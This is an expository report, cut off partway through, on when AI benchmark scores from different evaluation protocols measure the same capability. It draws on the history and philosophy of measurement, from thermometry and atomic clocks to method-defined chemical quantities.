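# When AI capability scores obtained under different evaluation protocols measure the same quantity

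## What goes into a capability score

An AI capability score is a number that shows how well an AI system did on a set of tasks, usually as the percentage it got right. The tasks come from a benchmark, a fixed collection of problems with a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Developers publish scores when they release a system, independent organisations re-run the tests, and researchers, companies and governments use the results to compare systems and follow progress. Most of the systems are large language models, programs that reply to text with text. Testing a model involves many choices about how to run the test, and two teams testing the same model on the same benchmark often choose differently. This report examines when their scores still measure the same thing.

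### From a task to a mark

The benchmark SWE-bench Verified collects coding tasks from real software projects. A task of this kind might be to fix a calendar program after a user reports that it gives the wrong weekday for dates after 29 February.

The model is the part that developers train. It consists of a very large set of numbers, fixed once training ends, and a calculation that uses them to assign a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a given text. On its own, it cannot open a file or run a program.

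The evaluator first writes a prompt, the text given to the model. Here it contains the user's complaint, an instruction to fix the fault, and perhaps some rules about how to present the fix. The evaluator chooses the wording even when the question is fixed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, compared several public implementations of GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. One implementation ends its prompt by asking the model to think step by step, while another specifies only the format of the final answer.

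The model produces only text, so to repair a program it needs a scaffold (also called a harness), which is software that gives it tools, memory and a loop of actions. The model outputs a request to open the calendar file, and the scaffold opens it and adds the contents to the model's text. The model then outputs a changed line, and the scaffold writes that line into the file and runs the program. This continues for perhaps a hundred rounds. When the record of these steps becomes too long for the model to take in, some scaffolds delete the oldest steps and others replace them with a summary. The environment is the computer on which the work happens, including the software and network access the evaluator has provided.

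Software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, a process called sampling. Its main setting is the temperature. Suppose that at temperature 1 two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares both numbers and rescales them to sum to one, which gives 0.94 and 0.06. At temperature 0, the software always picks the more likely token. The GPQA Diamond implementations that Epoch AI examined have default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. Because of sampling, a model may repair the calendar in one run and miss the fault in the next.

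The compute budget limits how many tokens, rounds, minutes and attempts a model can use. The number of attempts can greatly affect the score. If a model repairs the calendar one time in three, and the evaluator allows five independent attempts and counts the task as solved when any of them succeeds, the chance of success rises from 33 percent to 87 percent.

The last component is the grading rule, which turns the model's output into a mark. For coding tasks, it is usually a set of automatic tests. A repaired program gets a 1 if it passes all of them and a 0 otherwise, however close it came. For multiple-choice questions, a short program searches the output for a letter in the prescribed form. A correct answer in any other form gets no credit, and Epoch AI points out that a model can therefore score below blind guessing. Evaluators also need a rule for unfinished tasks. ARC Prize, a foundation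 that runs puzzle benchmarks, counts them as incorrect, according to the notes on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

### The score as a function of model and protocol

Call the full set of these choices the protocol: prompt, scaffold, sampling settings, budget, environment and grading rule. Write *m* for the model, *p* for the protocol, and *x*ᵢ(*m*, *p*) for the mark on task *i*, which is 1 or 0. With *n* tasks the score is

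S(*m*, *p*) = (100 / *n*) × [*x*₁(*m*, *p*) + *x*₂(*m*, *p*) + … + *x*ₙ(*m*, *p*)].

A score also depends on the tasks, which the notation leaves out because they stay the same from here on. As the notation shows, "the score of model A" has no value until someone specifies a protocol. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), a paper on the SWE-bench leaderboard, assigns scores to pairs, since each entry there comes from a model together with a scaffold. Scores can differ greatly between protocols. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report on interactive puzzle games, GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7 percent with one scaffold and 98.6 percent with another at the same reasoning-effort setting.

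The boundary between *m* and *p* depends partly on what the score is for. A company buying a finished coding product cares about the model and its scaffold as a unit, so it counts the scaffold as part of *m*. Someone who wants to know about the underlying model counts the scaffold as part of the test, *p*. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), a paper on how far agent leaderboards can be trusted, draws this distinction and advises people interested in the underlying model to test each model with several scaffolds, so that they do not credit the model with an advantage that comes from one scaffold.

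### The raw reading and the claim

If 1,200 of the 2,000 tasks in a run are marked 1, the score is 60. That score describes the run, and any statement about the model goes beyond it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* makes this distinction between an instrument's indications, or readings, and measurement outcomes. An indication is the instrument's state at the end of the process, such as digits on a display or marks on a questionnaire. An outcome is a claim to know something about the object being measured, normally with a margin of uncertainty, such as that a body has a mass of 20 grams, plus or minus 1.

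An instrument's reading and the quantity being measured need not be quantities of the same kind, according to the official vocabulary of the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). A mercury thermometer gives the length of a mercury column, but its user reports a temperature. Converting the length to a temperature requires a theory of how mercury expands, a calibration, and corrections for anything else that might have moved the column.

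The step from reading to claim is easy to overlook with a benchmark, because both are often the same number. From the 1,200 marks, an evaluator might conclude that model A would solve about 60 percent of tasks like these under the same protocol. This assumes that the 2,000 tasks are a fair sample of their kind. Or the evaluator might conclude that model A can solve 60 percent of such tasks, without mentioning a protocol. That is a claim about capability, meaning what the model is able to do rather than what it did in one test. It requires many more assumptions, including that the protocol brought out what the model could do. Evaluators try to ensure this through elicitation, which means choosing prompts, tools, budgets and sometimes extra training so that the model shows its ability. An evaluator who doubts that the elicitation was good enough might use the same 1,200 marks to support only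 a lower bound, that model A can solve at least 60 percent.

These claims differ in their measurand, which metrologists define as the "quantity intended to be measured". *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology*, an article on the current edition of the field's dictionary, infers from the word "intended" that analysts must decide what they are going to measure and state it when they publish. Announcements about AI models often don't specify it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the model in the ARC Prize report, says in its main text that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", meaning that it has reached the top of the scale, but identifies the scaffold only in a footnote.

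A measurand can also be stated but loosely defined. "Skill at repairing code" does not specify whether the model may search the web or how long it may work. Running more tasks does not reduce the resulting uncertainty, which metrologists call definitional uncertainty. NPL India, the country's national measurement laboratory, describes it as the part of the uncertainty that comes from the limited detail in the measurand's definition.

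### Two models that change places

In an invented example, two models are tested on a benchmark of 2,000 coding tasks under two protocols that share the same grading rule. Protocol P uses a plain scaffold that deletes the oldest steps when the record grows too long. Protocol Q uses a scaffold that summarises those steps, and allows twice as many rounds.

| | Protocol P | Protocol Q |
|---|---|---|
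| Model A | 60 | 75 |
| Model B | 66 | 70 |

Model B leads by six points under P and model A leads by five under Q. Such a reversal is a crossover.

Chance is the easiest explanation to check. If each task is an independent draw from a large pool of similar tasks, and each model attempts it once, the standard error of a score is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), where *s* is the score as a fraction and *n* is the number of tasks. For model A under P this is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 2,000), or 1.1 points, and the other three scores have standard errors between 1.0 and 1.1 points. These standard errors include the variation from both the choice of tasks in the benchmark and the random sampling of tokens.

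The gap between two scores has a larger standard error than either score, about 1.5 points under P and 1.4 under Q. B's lead under P is therefore about four standard errors and A's lead under Q about three and a half, so chance does not explain the crossover. If the models were really equal under Q, A would lead by five points or more about twice in ten thousand repetitions. These figures are probably cautious, because tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, which makes the gap vary less than the formula implies. Many near-identical tasks from a single software project would make it vary more. On a benchmark the size of GPQA Diamond, which has 198 tasks, a five-point lead would be little more than one standard error, and chance could explain it.

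### Three interpretations of the disagreement

One of the results may be wrong. Perhaps P threw away model A's half-finished repairs when it deleted old steps, and 60 is too low. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains an earlier model's poor results this way, attributing much of the model's confusion to a scaffold that discarded its reasoning after every action. On this interpretation, one discards or corrects the faulty results and compares the models on the sound ones. If the error is in P, A is better by five points. But the error could equally be in Q. Perhaps its longer runs gave model A time to find published solutions on the web, in which case 75 is too high and B is better by six.

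We can't tell which from the four numbers alone. *Overview and Rationale of VIM3*, a presentation from IMEKO, the international confederation of measurement societies, defines measurement error as a measured value minus a reference value. Calling 60 an error therefore requires reference evidence from outside the two scores, such as a log that shows the lost repairs. Model B's own scores also differ by four points, or 2.7 standard errors, so a fault that affected only model A would not explain everything in the table.

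Alternatively, both results may be correct because P and Q measure different quantities. P might measure how well a model repairs code with little memory of its earlier steps, and Q how well it does so with ample memory and time. Similarly, a sprinter can beat a marathon runner over 100 metres and lose to her over 42 kilometres without either result being wrong. ARC Prize, for example, says that its standard scaffold shows how models compare through one minimal interface, while its other scaffold shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it.

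Comparisons within a column of the table are then sound: B is better at what P measures, and A is better at what Q measures. Comparisons across columns are not sound, so model A's 75 under Q does not show that it is better than model B, which scored 66 under P. The difference between model A's 60 under P and its 75 under Q means that it passed 300 more tasks under Q, but this is the effect of changing the protocol, not a gain in a single ability. Averaging the columns does not produce an overall winner unless somebody first decides how much each quantity should count.

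The remaining possibility is that P and Q measure one quantity on different scales, as Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers do. Q would be the more generous protocol, and a conversion rule would turn any score under P into its equivalent under Q. This interpretation permits the most, because the rule would let us compare a model tested only under P with a model tested only under Q. If the rule is a straight line, like the one from Celsius to Fahrenheit, a gap twice as large as another under P is also twice as large under Q. If we know only that higher scores under P go with higher scores under Q, the order of the models carries over but the relative sizes of the gaps may not.

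A conversion of this kind, however, cannot reverse the order of two models. The rule would have to turn 60 into 75 and 66 into 70, so the model with more of the quantity would get the lower score. Two working thermometers agree on which of two rooms is warmer. If model B had scored 79 under Q, a common scale would have been possible, though two models would be far too few to establish the rule.

P and Q scores can share a common scale despite the crossover only if some of the scores contain error. Suppose that tests of many other models showed Q scores running four points above P scores, as model B's do. Model A's P score of 60 would then convert to 64 under Q, but its actual Q score is 75. Someone who thinks P and Q measure the same quantity will attribute the 11-point gap to a fault in one of the tests, while someone who thinks they measure different quantities will attribute it to a real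 difference between two abilities. Deciding between these views requires an account of what makes two procedures measurements of the same quantity.

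## When two procedures count as measuring one quantity

### One concept for each operation

On the strictest view, two different procedures never measure the same quantity. The physicist Percy Bridgman came close to holding this in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927). He held that a concept "is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations", a view philosophers call operationalism. On this view, anyone who can find the length of any object knows all there is to know about what length means. Laying a metre stick end to end across a field and timing a pulse of light across it are different operations, so strictly they define two concepts, and each should have its own name.

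Bridgman wanted physicists to notice when they changed the operation used to measure something, partly because he had to make such changes himself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, at which every existing gauge broke down, so he had to devise new gauges as he went. He had also learned from Einstein that overlooking a change of operation could mislead physicists. They had assumed that "simultaneous" meant the same for two distant events as for two events side by side, although judging the distant case takes a different operation, such as checking whether light from both events reaches the midpoint at the same moment. That assumption failed for fast-moving observers.

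Bridgman did allow different procedures to share a name. When physicists take a concept into a range where the old operation is impossible, they choose a new one that gives the same numbers, within experimental error, wherever both work. Bridgman regarded this agreement only as a "practical justification for retaining the same name". For example, a mercury thermometer is useless in a furnace that melts iron, so engineers judge the temperature there from the light the metal gives off. If the two methods agree at 300 degrees, both results can be called "temperature", but that agreement isn't evidence about 1,500 degrees.

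The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on measurement summarises two objections to operationalism by the philosopher of science Carl Hempel. The first is that operationalists could not define words for dispositions, such as "soluble". Sugar is soluble even when it is dry, but if the word refers only to what happens when somebody puts sugar in water, it has no clear application to a lump that stays dry. The second is that operationalism produces far too many concepts. If every type of thermometer has its own temperature, the law relating a gas's pressure to its temperature splits into a law for mercury thermometers, a law for alcohol thermometers and so on. A concept is useful to science when it appears in many laws, and each of these separate temperature concepts would appear in very few.

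Operationalism also has trouble accounting for error. If temperature is whatever this thermometer reads, this thermometer cannot be wrong. An operationalist might reply that a cracked thermometer no longer carries out the specified operation, but then somebody has to decide which departures from the specification matter. Bridgman saw that even small details could raise this question. Discussing how to measure a moving street car with a metre stick, he asked whether it matters how one jumps aboard, and he left the answer to experiment. But anyone who concludes from an experiment that both ways of jumping give the same length is already treating them as two ways of measuring one length.

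### Choosing a standard

Conventionalists accept that many procedures can share a concept, and hold that people must choose the rule that connects the concept to them. The physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach argued for this in 1896 from the behaviour of thermometers. Readings from Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004), a history of how scientists learned to measure heat, show the difficulty. Each row shows what three thermometers read under the same conditions, in degrees Celsius.

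| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The mercury and water thermometers agree at 0 and 100 because their makers marked the liquid's level in freezing water as 0 and in boiling water as 100, then divided the space between into equal steps. They disagree widely in the middle, where a bath that is halfway from freezing to boiling by the mercury thermometer is only about a quarter of the way by the water thermometer.

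Testing which liquid expands evenly as it gets hotter requires a series of baths whose temperatures rise in equal steps, and preparing those baths requires a thermometer whose scale is already known to be even. Mach concluded that the question has no answer until people choose a standard liquid. If they choose mercury, mercury expands evenly by definition and alcohol does not.

The logical positivist Hans Reichenbach made a similar argument about length in 1927. Suppose that a force stretches all objects in the same proportion when they move from one place to another. A measuring rod would stretch too, so no observation could reveal the force. Reichenbach inferred that "a measuring rod keeps its length when someone carries it" is a rule for deciding which lengths to call equal, and so is neither true nor false.

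On this view, two thermometers measure one quantity if both are used to apply the concept that the standard defines, perhaps with a table to convert between their readings. But such a table proves little by itself, because one exists for any two readings that always rise together, such as a growing child's height and shoe size. Sometimes no table exists, as with water and mercury thermometers near freezing. Water shrinks as it warms from 0 to 4 degrees and expands above that, while mercury expands throughout, so one water level can correspond to two mercury readings.

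Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, objects that conventionalists overlooked how much the choice of a standard depends on experiment. Physicists in the mid-nineteenth century chose air as the thermometric fluid after detailed work on which thermometers gave reproducible results. Standards also tend to improve gradually. The designers of today's atomic timescale were careful to keep it compatible with the older astronomical ones while greatly reducing the uncertainty, which they would have had little reason to do if they were replacing one arbitrary rule with another.

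### Realism and the missing law

Realists about measurement, including Henry Byerly and Vincent Lazara, Chris Swoyer, and J. D. Trout, hold that a bath has a temperature regardless of whether or how anyone measures it. On their view, two thermometers measure the same quantity when both respond to that temperature.

Realists' best argument is based on agreement between procedures. If a mercury thermometer, a gas thermometer and an electrical sensor all give 60 degrees for the same bath, the natural explanation is that all three respond to the same fact about it. Realists can also explain what scientists mean by error, which is the distance between the measured value and the true one, and why newer instruments tend to be more accurate than older ones. Someone who thinks a quantity has no value apart from a chosen procedure has a harder time explaining what has improved.

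But a realist still has to say how anyone could find out that a thermometer gives the true temperature. Chang calls the obstacle the problem of nomic measurement, from the Greek word for law, and it arises in four steps:

1. We want to know a quantity X, here temperature.
2. We cannot observe X directly, so we observe something else, Y, here the height of a column of mercury.
3. To infer X from Y, we need the law that connects them, X = *f*(Y).
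4. To test that law, we would have to compare values of Y with values of X, and we have no values of X until we know the law.

Thermometer makers usually take *f* to be a straight line. If the mercury stands at height *h*₀ in freezing water and *h*₁₀₀ in boiling water, then at any other height *h* the temperature is

X = 100 × (*h* − *h*₀) / (*h*₁₀₀ − *h*₀).

The two end points are correct by definition, but every reading between them depends on the assumption that mercury expands evenly. The maker of an alcohol thermometer uses the same formula and assumes that alcohol expands evenly. These assumptions cannot both be true, because the two thermometers' readings differ by six degrees in the middle of the scale.

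In work published in 1772, Jean-André De Luc tried to produce known temperatures without relying on a thermometer. Equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, mixed in an insulated vessel, should reach a temperature exactly halfway between the two. On De Luc's scale, which had 80 degrees from freezing to boiling, halfway was 40. His mercury thermometer read 38.6 in this mixture, while thermometers filled with olive oil, alcohol and water read 37.8, 33.7 and 19.2. Mercury came closest, and De Luc declared that nature had surely given us mercury for making thermometers.

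De Luc's calculation works only if water takes the same amount of heat to warm by one degree at every temperature. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, while René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler. To settle the disagreement, someone would have had to measure that amount of heat at different temperatures, using a thermometer they could trust.

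### Regnault's test

Henri Victor Regnault, a French experimenter who published his results in 1847, made progress by setting a weaker requirement than accuracy. A thermometer that gives true temperatures must at least give the same reading under the same circumstances, and all good thermometers of one type must agree with one another. Chang uses Regnault's term for this, comparability, which one can check without any theory of heat.

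Mercury failed. Regnault compared mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass, with an air thermometer as the reference. Two of them gave these readings:

| Air thermometer | Mercury in Choisy-le-Roi crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 |

The glass expands as well as the mercury, so the height of the column depends on both. Makers adjust each thermometer to be right at 0 and 100 degrees, which hides the difference at ordinary temperatures, but at 350 degrees the two thermometers differed by 6.5 degrees.

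Air thermometers did far better. Regnault filled two of them to different densities, so that in melting ice the pressure was 763 millimetres of mercury in one and 583 in the other. In comparisons up to about 340 degrees, their readings never differed by more than 0.3 degrees. He decided to use only air thermometers for temperatures above 100 degrees.

Some of the air in Regnault's apparatus sat in thin tubes outside the heated vessel, and he measured its temperature with mercury thermometers, the type he was discrediting. Chang finds this acceptable because the tubes held little air and mercury thermometers are fairly accurate near room temperature. Besides, Regnault was checking whether the final readings agreed, regardless of how he obtained them.

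The test relies on what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property has no more than one definite value in a given situation. Without it, a bath could be at both 360.5 and 354.0 degrees, and the disagreement would not count against mercury. Chang thinks that neither logic nor experience can justify the principle, and that people rely on it because they cannot accept anything that violates it as real. Even with the principle, the disagreement counts against mercury only if both thermometers are supposed to measure the same property. A strict follower of Bridgman could say that the bath has two properties, a crystal-temperature of 360.5 and an ordinary-glass-temperature of 354.0, each with a single value.

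Comparability also doesn't show that air expands evenly with temperature. If we relabel every air thermometer by squaring its reading and dividing by 100, freezing stays at 0 and boiling at 100, but 50 becomes 25. Any two thermometers that agreed before will still agree, so the test gives no reason to prefer either scale. Several types of thermometer might also pass, each agreeing with its own kind but not with the others. Regnault found a hint of this among gases. At around 320 degrees, a thermometer that Chang's table lists as filled with sulfuric acid differed from an air thermometer by almost three degrees.

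Chang concludes that measurement neither has nor needs a foundation that comes before everything else. People first judged hot and cold by feel. They noticed that fluids expand roughly as things feel hotter, and built thermoscopes, which show only that one thing is hotter than another. When the thermoscope and the feeling conflicted, they trusted the thermoscope. Caves, for example, feel colder in summer than in winter but are actually warmer. Numbered thermometers came next, then better ones, and each stage relied on the one before while correcting it. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration.

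### Error or a different quantity

Eran Tal has argued that when two procedures disagree, evidence alone cannot show whether one is in error or they measure different quantities. This is because systematic error affects every repetition in the same way and so does not average out.

Let *y*₁ and *y*₂ be the average readings of two instruments after many repetitions. If both measure one quantity *q*, then *y*₁ = *q* + *e*₁ and *y*₂ = *q* + *e*₂, where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are systematic errors. If each accurately measures a different quantity, then *y*₁ = *q*₁ and *y*₂ = *q*₂. The experimenter observes only the gap between the readings, which is *e*₁ − *e*₂ in the first case and *q*₁ − *q*₂ in the second. More repetitions don't change the gap. If a third instrument agrees with the first, this shows that the second is in error only if the third also measures *q*, which is the kind of claim in dispute.

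Agreement between two instruments does not prove that they measure the same quantity. They may agree because they share an error, or because two different quantities happen to coincide over the range tested.

*Calibrating The Theory of Model Mediated Measurement* (Jalloh, 2024) describes Tal's account of how scientists decide whether two instruments measure the same quantity. Before experimenters can look for systematic errors in the instruments, they have to assume that both measure the same quantity, which Tal calls the common quantity assumption. They then build a model of each measuring process, a simplified description of how the instrument interacts with the object and its surroundings, and use it to correct the readings. They keep the assumption if the corrected values agree within their stated uncertainties and the models fit the rest of what physicists know. Otherwise, they look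 for a missing influence, enlarge the uncertainties or eventually give up the assumption.

Regnault's mercury thermometers show why this helps. An operationalist would say that two thermometers made of different glass measure two temperatures, and a conventionalist would choose a standard and record deviations from it. A physicist who models how each kind of glass expands can instead calculate how far each thermometer should depart from the air thermometer. If correcting for these departures makes the two readings agree, she has good reason to say that the instruments measure one temperature with different errors, even though the uncorrected readings differ.

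Atomic clocks are a more exact example. Metrologists define the second as 9,192,631,770 periods of the radiation from a particular transition in a caesium atom. As Isaac (2019) notes in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, the definition refers to an atom at absolute zero, and no clock can meet that condition. Anything warmer than absolute zero gives off thermal (black-body) radiation, which slightly lowers the atom's frequency. At room temperature (300 kelvin), the shift is about 1.7 parts in 10¹⁴, or one second in roughly two million years. The shift grows with the fourth power of the temperature, so it is about 200 times smaller in surroundings cooled to 80 kelvin.

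A clock in a warm chamber and a clock in a cold one will therefore tick at different rates even if both work perfectly. Metrologists say that both measure the second as defined, rather than a warm second and a cold second, and they use a model of the radiation to correct each clock to absolute zero. Besides explaining the gap between the clocks, the model predicts that cooling a chamber from 300 to 200 kelvin should reduce the shift to about a fifth of its former size.

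Someone who insisted on two kinds of second could also accept that prediction, as a law relating one kind to the other, so the evidence still doesn't settle whether there are one or two. The reason to prefer a single second is that it fits with the rest of physics, where caesium atoms obey the same laws in warm rooms and cold ones. The choice also depends on the definition, which did not mention temperature until 1997, when the International Committee for Weights and Measures specified absolute zero. Before then, a metrologist who left out the correction could have claimed to be following the definition as written.

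### Theory, dimensions and fixed points

Tal's account relies heavily on models, so one may ask what stops experimenters from reconciling any two procedures by inventing suitable errors. In *Let's Take the Metaphysical Bull by the Horns* (2018), Bas van Fraassen argues that a physical theory, together with its scientific background, determines which operations count as measurements of a quantity. The results of all those operations must then agree within their margins of error. If they don't, he concludes that there is no such quantity.

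His everyday example is measuring the flow of air into a car engine. One kind of sensor uses the cooling of a hot wire, and another uses a small vane that the air pushes round. The devices look nothing alike, but they count as measuring the same flow because the equations for a moving gas relate both the cooling and the turning to it, and anyone can check whether their signals are consistent. By contrast, good clocks in relative motion give discordant times for the same journey, so physicists replaced classical duration, the single quantity that all clocks were supposed to measure, with the space-time interval.

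Van Fraassen, an empiricist, thinks this settles everything that needs settling. On his account, "temperature" refers to an element in the models of a theory, and he sets aside whether it also refers to something in nature. The history of measurement fits this account less neatly. Regnault made progress by using as little theory of heat as he could, and geodesists measured the shape of the earth before they shared a general theory of it. Theory may be what finally identifies a quantity, but people have often had to start measuring before the theory was settled.

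Jalloh wants evidence for the common quantity assumption that doesn't depend on modeling either instrument. He finds it in dimensions, the combinations of length, mass, time and so on that make up a physical quantity. Speed is a length divided by a time, and no correct equation sets a speed equal to a mass. So if two procedures measure the same quantity, what they measure must have the same dimension.

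One can measure pressure by placing a weight on a piston and dividing the force by the piston's area. Force has the dimension mass × length / time², so pressure has the dimension mass / (length × time²). Another method might use the energy stored per unit volume of a compressed material. Energy has the dimension mass × length² / time², and dividing by length³ also gives mass / (length × time²). If the dimensions had differed, adjusting the gauges could not have made the two methods measure the same quantity.

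This check matters most when a new instrument measures beyond the range of an old one, as Bridgman's gauges did. The two may agree where their ranges overlap, while the new one develops an error only at pressures the old one cannot reach. Jalloh argues that if the dimensions still match beyond the overlap, the hypothesis that both instruments measure the same quantity has independent support. This support is limited because a matching dimension is necessary but far from sufficient for two quantities to be the same. Energy and torque, for example, have the same dimension but are different quantities.

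Isaac defends a modest realism. He accepts that measurement depends on models and history but argues that some results still reveal how things are. His main example is Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a mole, which is a standard amount of substance. Jean Perrin calculated it from the random motion of small particles in a fluid. Robert Millikan measured the charge of a single electron with drops of oil, then divided the known charge of a mole of electrons by his result. In modern figures that is 96,485 coulombs divided by 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, or 6.02 × 10²³. The random motion that Perrin used as evidence was noise in Millikan's experiment. Other physicists got similar values from the glow of hot bodies and the blue of the sky.

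All these methods assume that matter consists of particles, so Isaac does not count their agreement as proof of particles, but none of them assumes the value they agree on. He also points out that early measurements of the constant gave two or three significant figures, and that physicists had more than nine by 2014. Scientists can make a classification more coherent by redrawing its boundaries, as they did when they stopped calling Pluto a planet, but they cannot bring 360.5 closer to 354.0 that way, because the distance between two numbers is fixed before anyone uses them to measure. Repeated measurements converge only if something in the world is stable. Isaac concludes that successful measurement reveals fixed points, such as the boiling point of water and the freezing point of oxygen, and the pattern of distances between them, whatever later theories imply about heat.

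It seems hard to deny that there is something stable, but the distances between fixed points are more debatable. In Chang's table, a bath that reads 50 on the mercury thermometer is midway between freezing and boiling, while on the water thermometer it is almost three times as far from boiling as from freezing. The order of the fixed points may stay the same whichever instrument is used, but their spacing depends on which instruments one trusts. Isaac can reply that independent methods of measuring temperature converge on one spacing and that the water thermometer is not among them. But Tal also asks for convergence, and establishing it requires models.

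The remaining disagreement is about what convergence means. *Quantum Measurement without Ontology* (2026) describes it as a dispute over accuracy. For a realist, an accurate outcome represents the true value of the quantity. For a coherentist such as Tal, accuracy is a kind of predictive success, and outcomes are objective because the models of many measuring processes cohere. Tal does not rule out that outcomes also align with a true value, but he does not need one to explain how metrologists work.

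### Shared conditions and disputed ones

All of these philosophers would expect two procedures to give stable results when repeated before calling them measurements of one quantity, or even giving their results one name. They would also expect the results to agree within the stated uncertainties, after any legitimate corrections, wherever both procedures apply. None of them would treat this agreement as proof that the procedures agree outside the shared range. Realists and coherentists may extrapolate with more confidence than Bridgman would, but they need a reason to think that no new error appears outside the shared range.

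Philosophers disagree about what is needed, besides agreement between their results, for two procedures to measure the same quantity. Van Fraassen requires a theory that classifies both procedures as measurements of the quantity, and realists require a property that both respond to. Bridgman thought nothing could be enough, because agreement only justifies using the same name for what the two procedures measure. These differences rarely affect laboratory work, since a realist and a coherentist would correct the same clock by the same amount.

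Whether two procedures count as measuring one quantity depends partly on which corrections are allowed, and this is disputed. On Bridgman's strict view, a corrected procedure is a new operation with its own concept. A conventionalist can accept any correction that brings an instrument into line with the standard. Tal also requires the model behind the correction to fit with what else is known about the instrument and the quantity. For example, if one mercury thermometer reads 6.5 degrees higher than another, and a physicist calculates that difference from the expansion of the two kinds of glass, their agreement after correction is evidence that they measure the same quantity. It isn't evidence if she subtracts 6.5 degrees only because the other thermometer reads lower.

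For models A and B, the evaluator would therefore need more than a log of lost repairs to attribute the whole 11-point gap to error. They would also have to work out, independently of the gap, how many points those losses took off the score. Jalloh's check cannot help, because all percentages of solved tasks are dimensionless.

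## Quantities defined by their procedure

Metrologists can make a measurement procedure part of a quantity's definition, which avoids arguments over whether another procedure measures the same quantity. Engineers do this with impact toughness, the energy that a swinging hammer loses when it breaks a notched metal bar. A different notch gives a different energy, and engineers don't call either value the bar's true toughness.

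CCQM (2019), a report from the international committee for measurement in chemistry and biology, uses the definition of such quantities in the standard ISO 17034. A documented and widely accepted procedure defines the quantity, and "only results obtained by the same procedure can be compared" to it. The standard's other examples include crude fibre in food and extractable lead in soil. Bridgman came close to treating all quantities this way, whereas ISO 17034 applies the definition only to particular ones.

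Naming a procedure reduces definitional uncertainty, which JCGM describes as the practical minimum uncertainty in any measurement of a given measurand. Suppose the definition of "skill at repairing code" permits either protocol P or protocol Q, so that any value from 60 to 75 is defensible for model A. When a value could lie anywhere in a range, metrologists often take its standard uncertainty to be the range's width divided by √12, which here is 15/√12 = 4.3 points. Combining this with the sampling error of 1.1 points gives √(4.3² + 1.1²) = 4.5 points. With ten times as many tasks, the sampling error falls to 0.3 points, but the total falls only to 4.3. If the evaluator instead narrows the question by defining the measurand as the score under P, the 4.3 points of definitional uncertainty disappear, apart from any due to details that P leaves open.

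NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tells its scientists that when a method defines the quantity being measured (the measurand), they should say so, identify the method, and choose a name that shows it, for example by adding the word "conventional". The uncertainty they state depends on how much results vary within and between laboratories and on how well they believe they carried out the method.

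### Acidity, moisture and protein

Chemists define pH, the measure of acidity, as −log₁₀ *a*(H⁺), where *a*(H⁺) is the activity, or effective concentration, of hydrogen ions. No thermodynamically valid method can measure the activity of a single kind of ion. The Harned cell, which chemists use for the most authoritative pH measurements, responds to hydrogen and chloride ions together. It gives them the product *a*(H⁺)γ(Cl⁻), where γ(Cl⁻) is a correction factor for chloride. To get the pH they need that factor separately:

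pH = −log₁₀[*a*(H⁺)γ(Cl⁻)] + log₁₀ γ(Cl⁻).

The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) solved the problem by agreement. Chemists calculate γ(Cl⁻) with the Bates–Guggenheim convention, a formula based on a theory of how ions interact in dilute solutions. If the formula gives 0.78, the last term is −0.11. A rival formula that gave 0.80 would raise the pH by 0.01, and no measurement could show which was right. The convention covers only dilute solutions in water between 5 and 50 °C. In 2002 IUPAC also described how to connect pH fully to the international system of units, by adding an uncertainty for the convention itself. A chemist can therefore report pH as the convention defines it, with a smaller uncertainty, or as a value fully connected to the international system, with a larger one.

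To measure the moisture in grain, a laboratory weighs a sample, dries it in an oven and weighs it again. If 10 grams become 8.7, the moisture is 13 percent. But the loss depends on the oven temperature and the drying time, and substances other than water can also evaporate. According to an international recommendation that CCQM cites, national oven methods vary widely in procedures and results, so national authorities fix the legal reference method. "13 percent moisture" can therefore mean different things in different countries.

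Food laboratories use the Kjeldahl method to report protein, although it measures nitrogen. The analyst multiplies the nitrogen by an agreed factor that depends on the type of food. A sample with 2 percent nitrogen contains 12.5 percent protein if the factor is 6.25, and 11.4 percent if it is 5.7. Nitrogen from anything other than protein also counts towards the result. CCQM recommends claiming only the amount of nitrogen in the sample. For a method used to find the surface area of powders, it similarly advises claiming how much nitrogen or argon gas sticks to the surface rather than the area.

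An evaluator could follow the same advice by reporting that model A produced 1,200 programs that passed the automatic tests. To report that model A repaired 1,200 programs, the evaluator would have to assume that the tests catch every bad repair, much as someone reporting a protein figure has to assume that the conversion factor is right.

### Four criteria and a benchmark

CCQM wanted to decide which method-defined quantities belong in an international database of the measurement services that national laboratories offer. It set four criteria, all of which a quantity must meet:

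1. It falls within the committee's remit.
2. There is international agreement on it and a specific definition for its field of use. National or regional agreement is not enough.
3. It is a stable reference point in time, with clear and reproducible references that do not depend on a specific material.
4. The method, as the national laboratory applies it, is the highest reference in its calibration chain. Routine tests and data-processing algorithms do not qualify.

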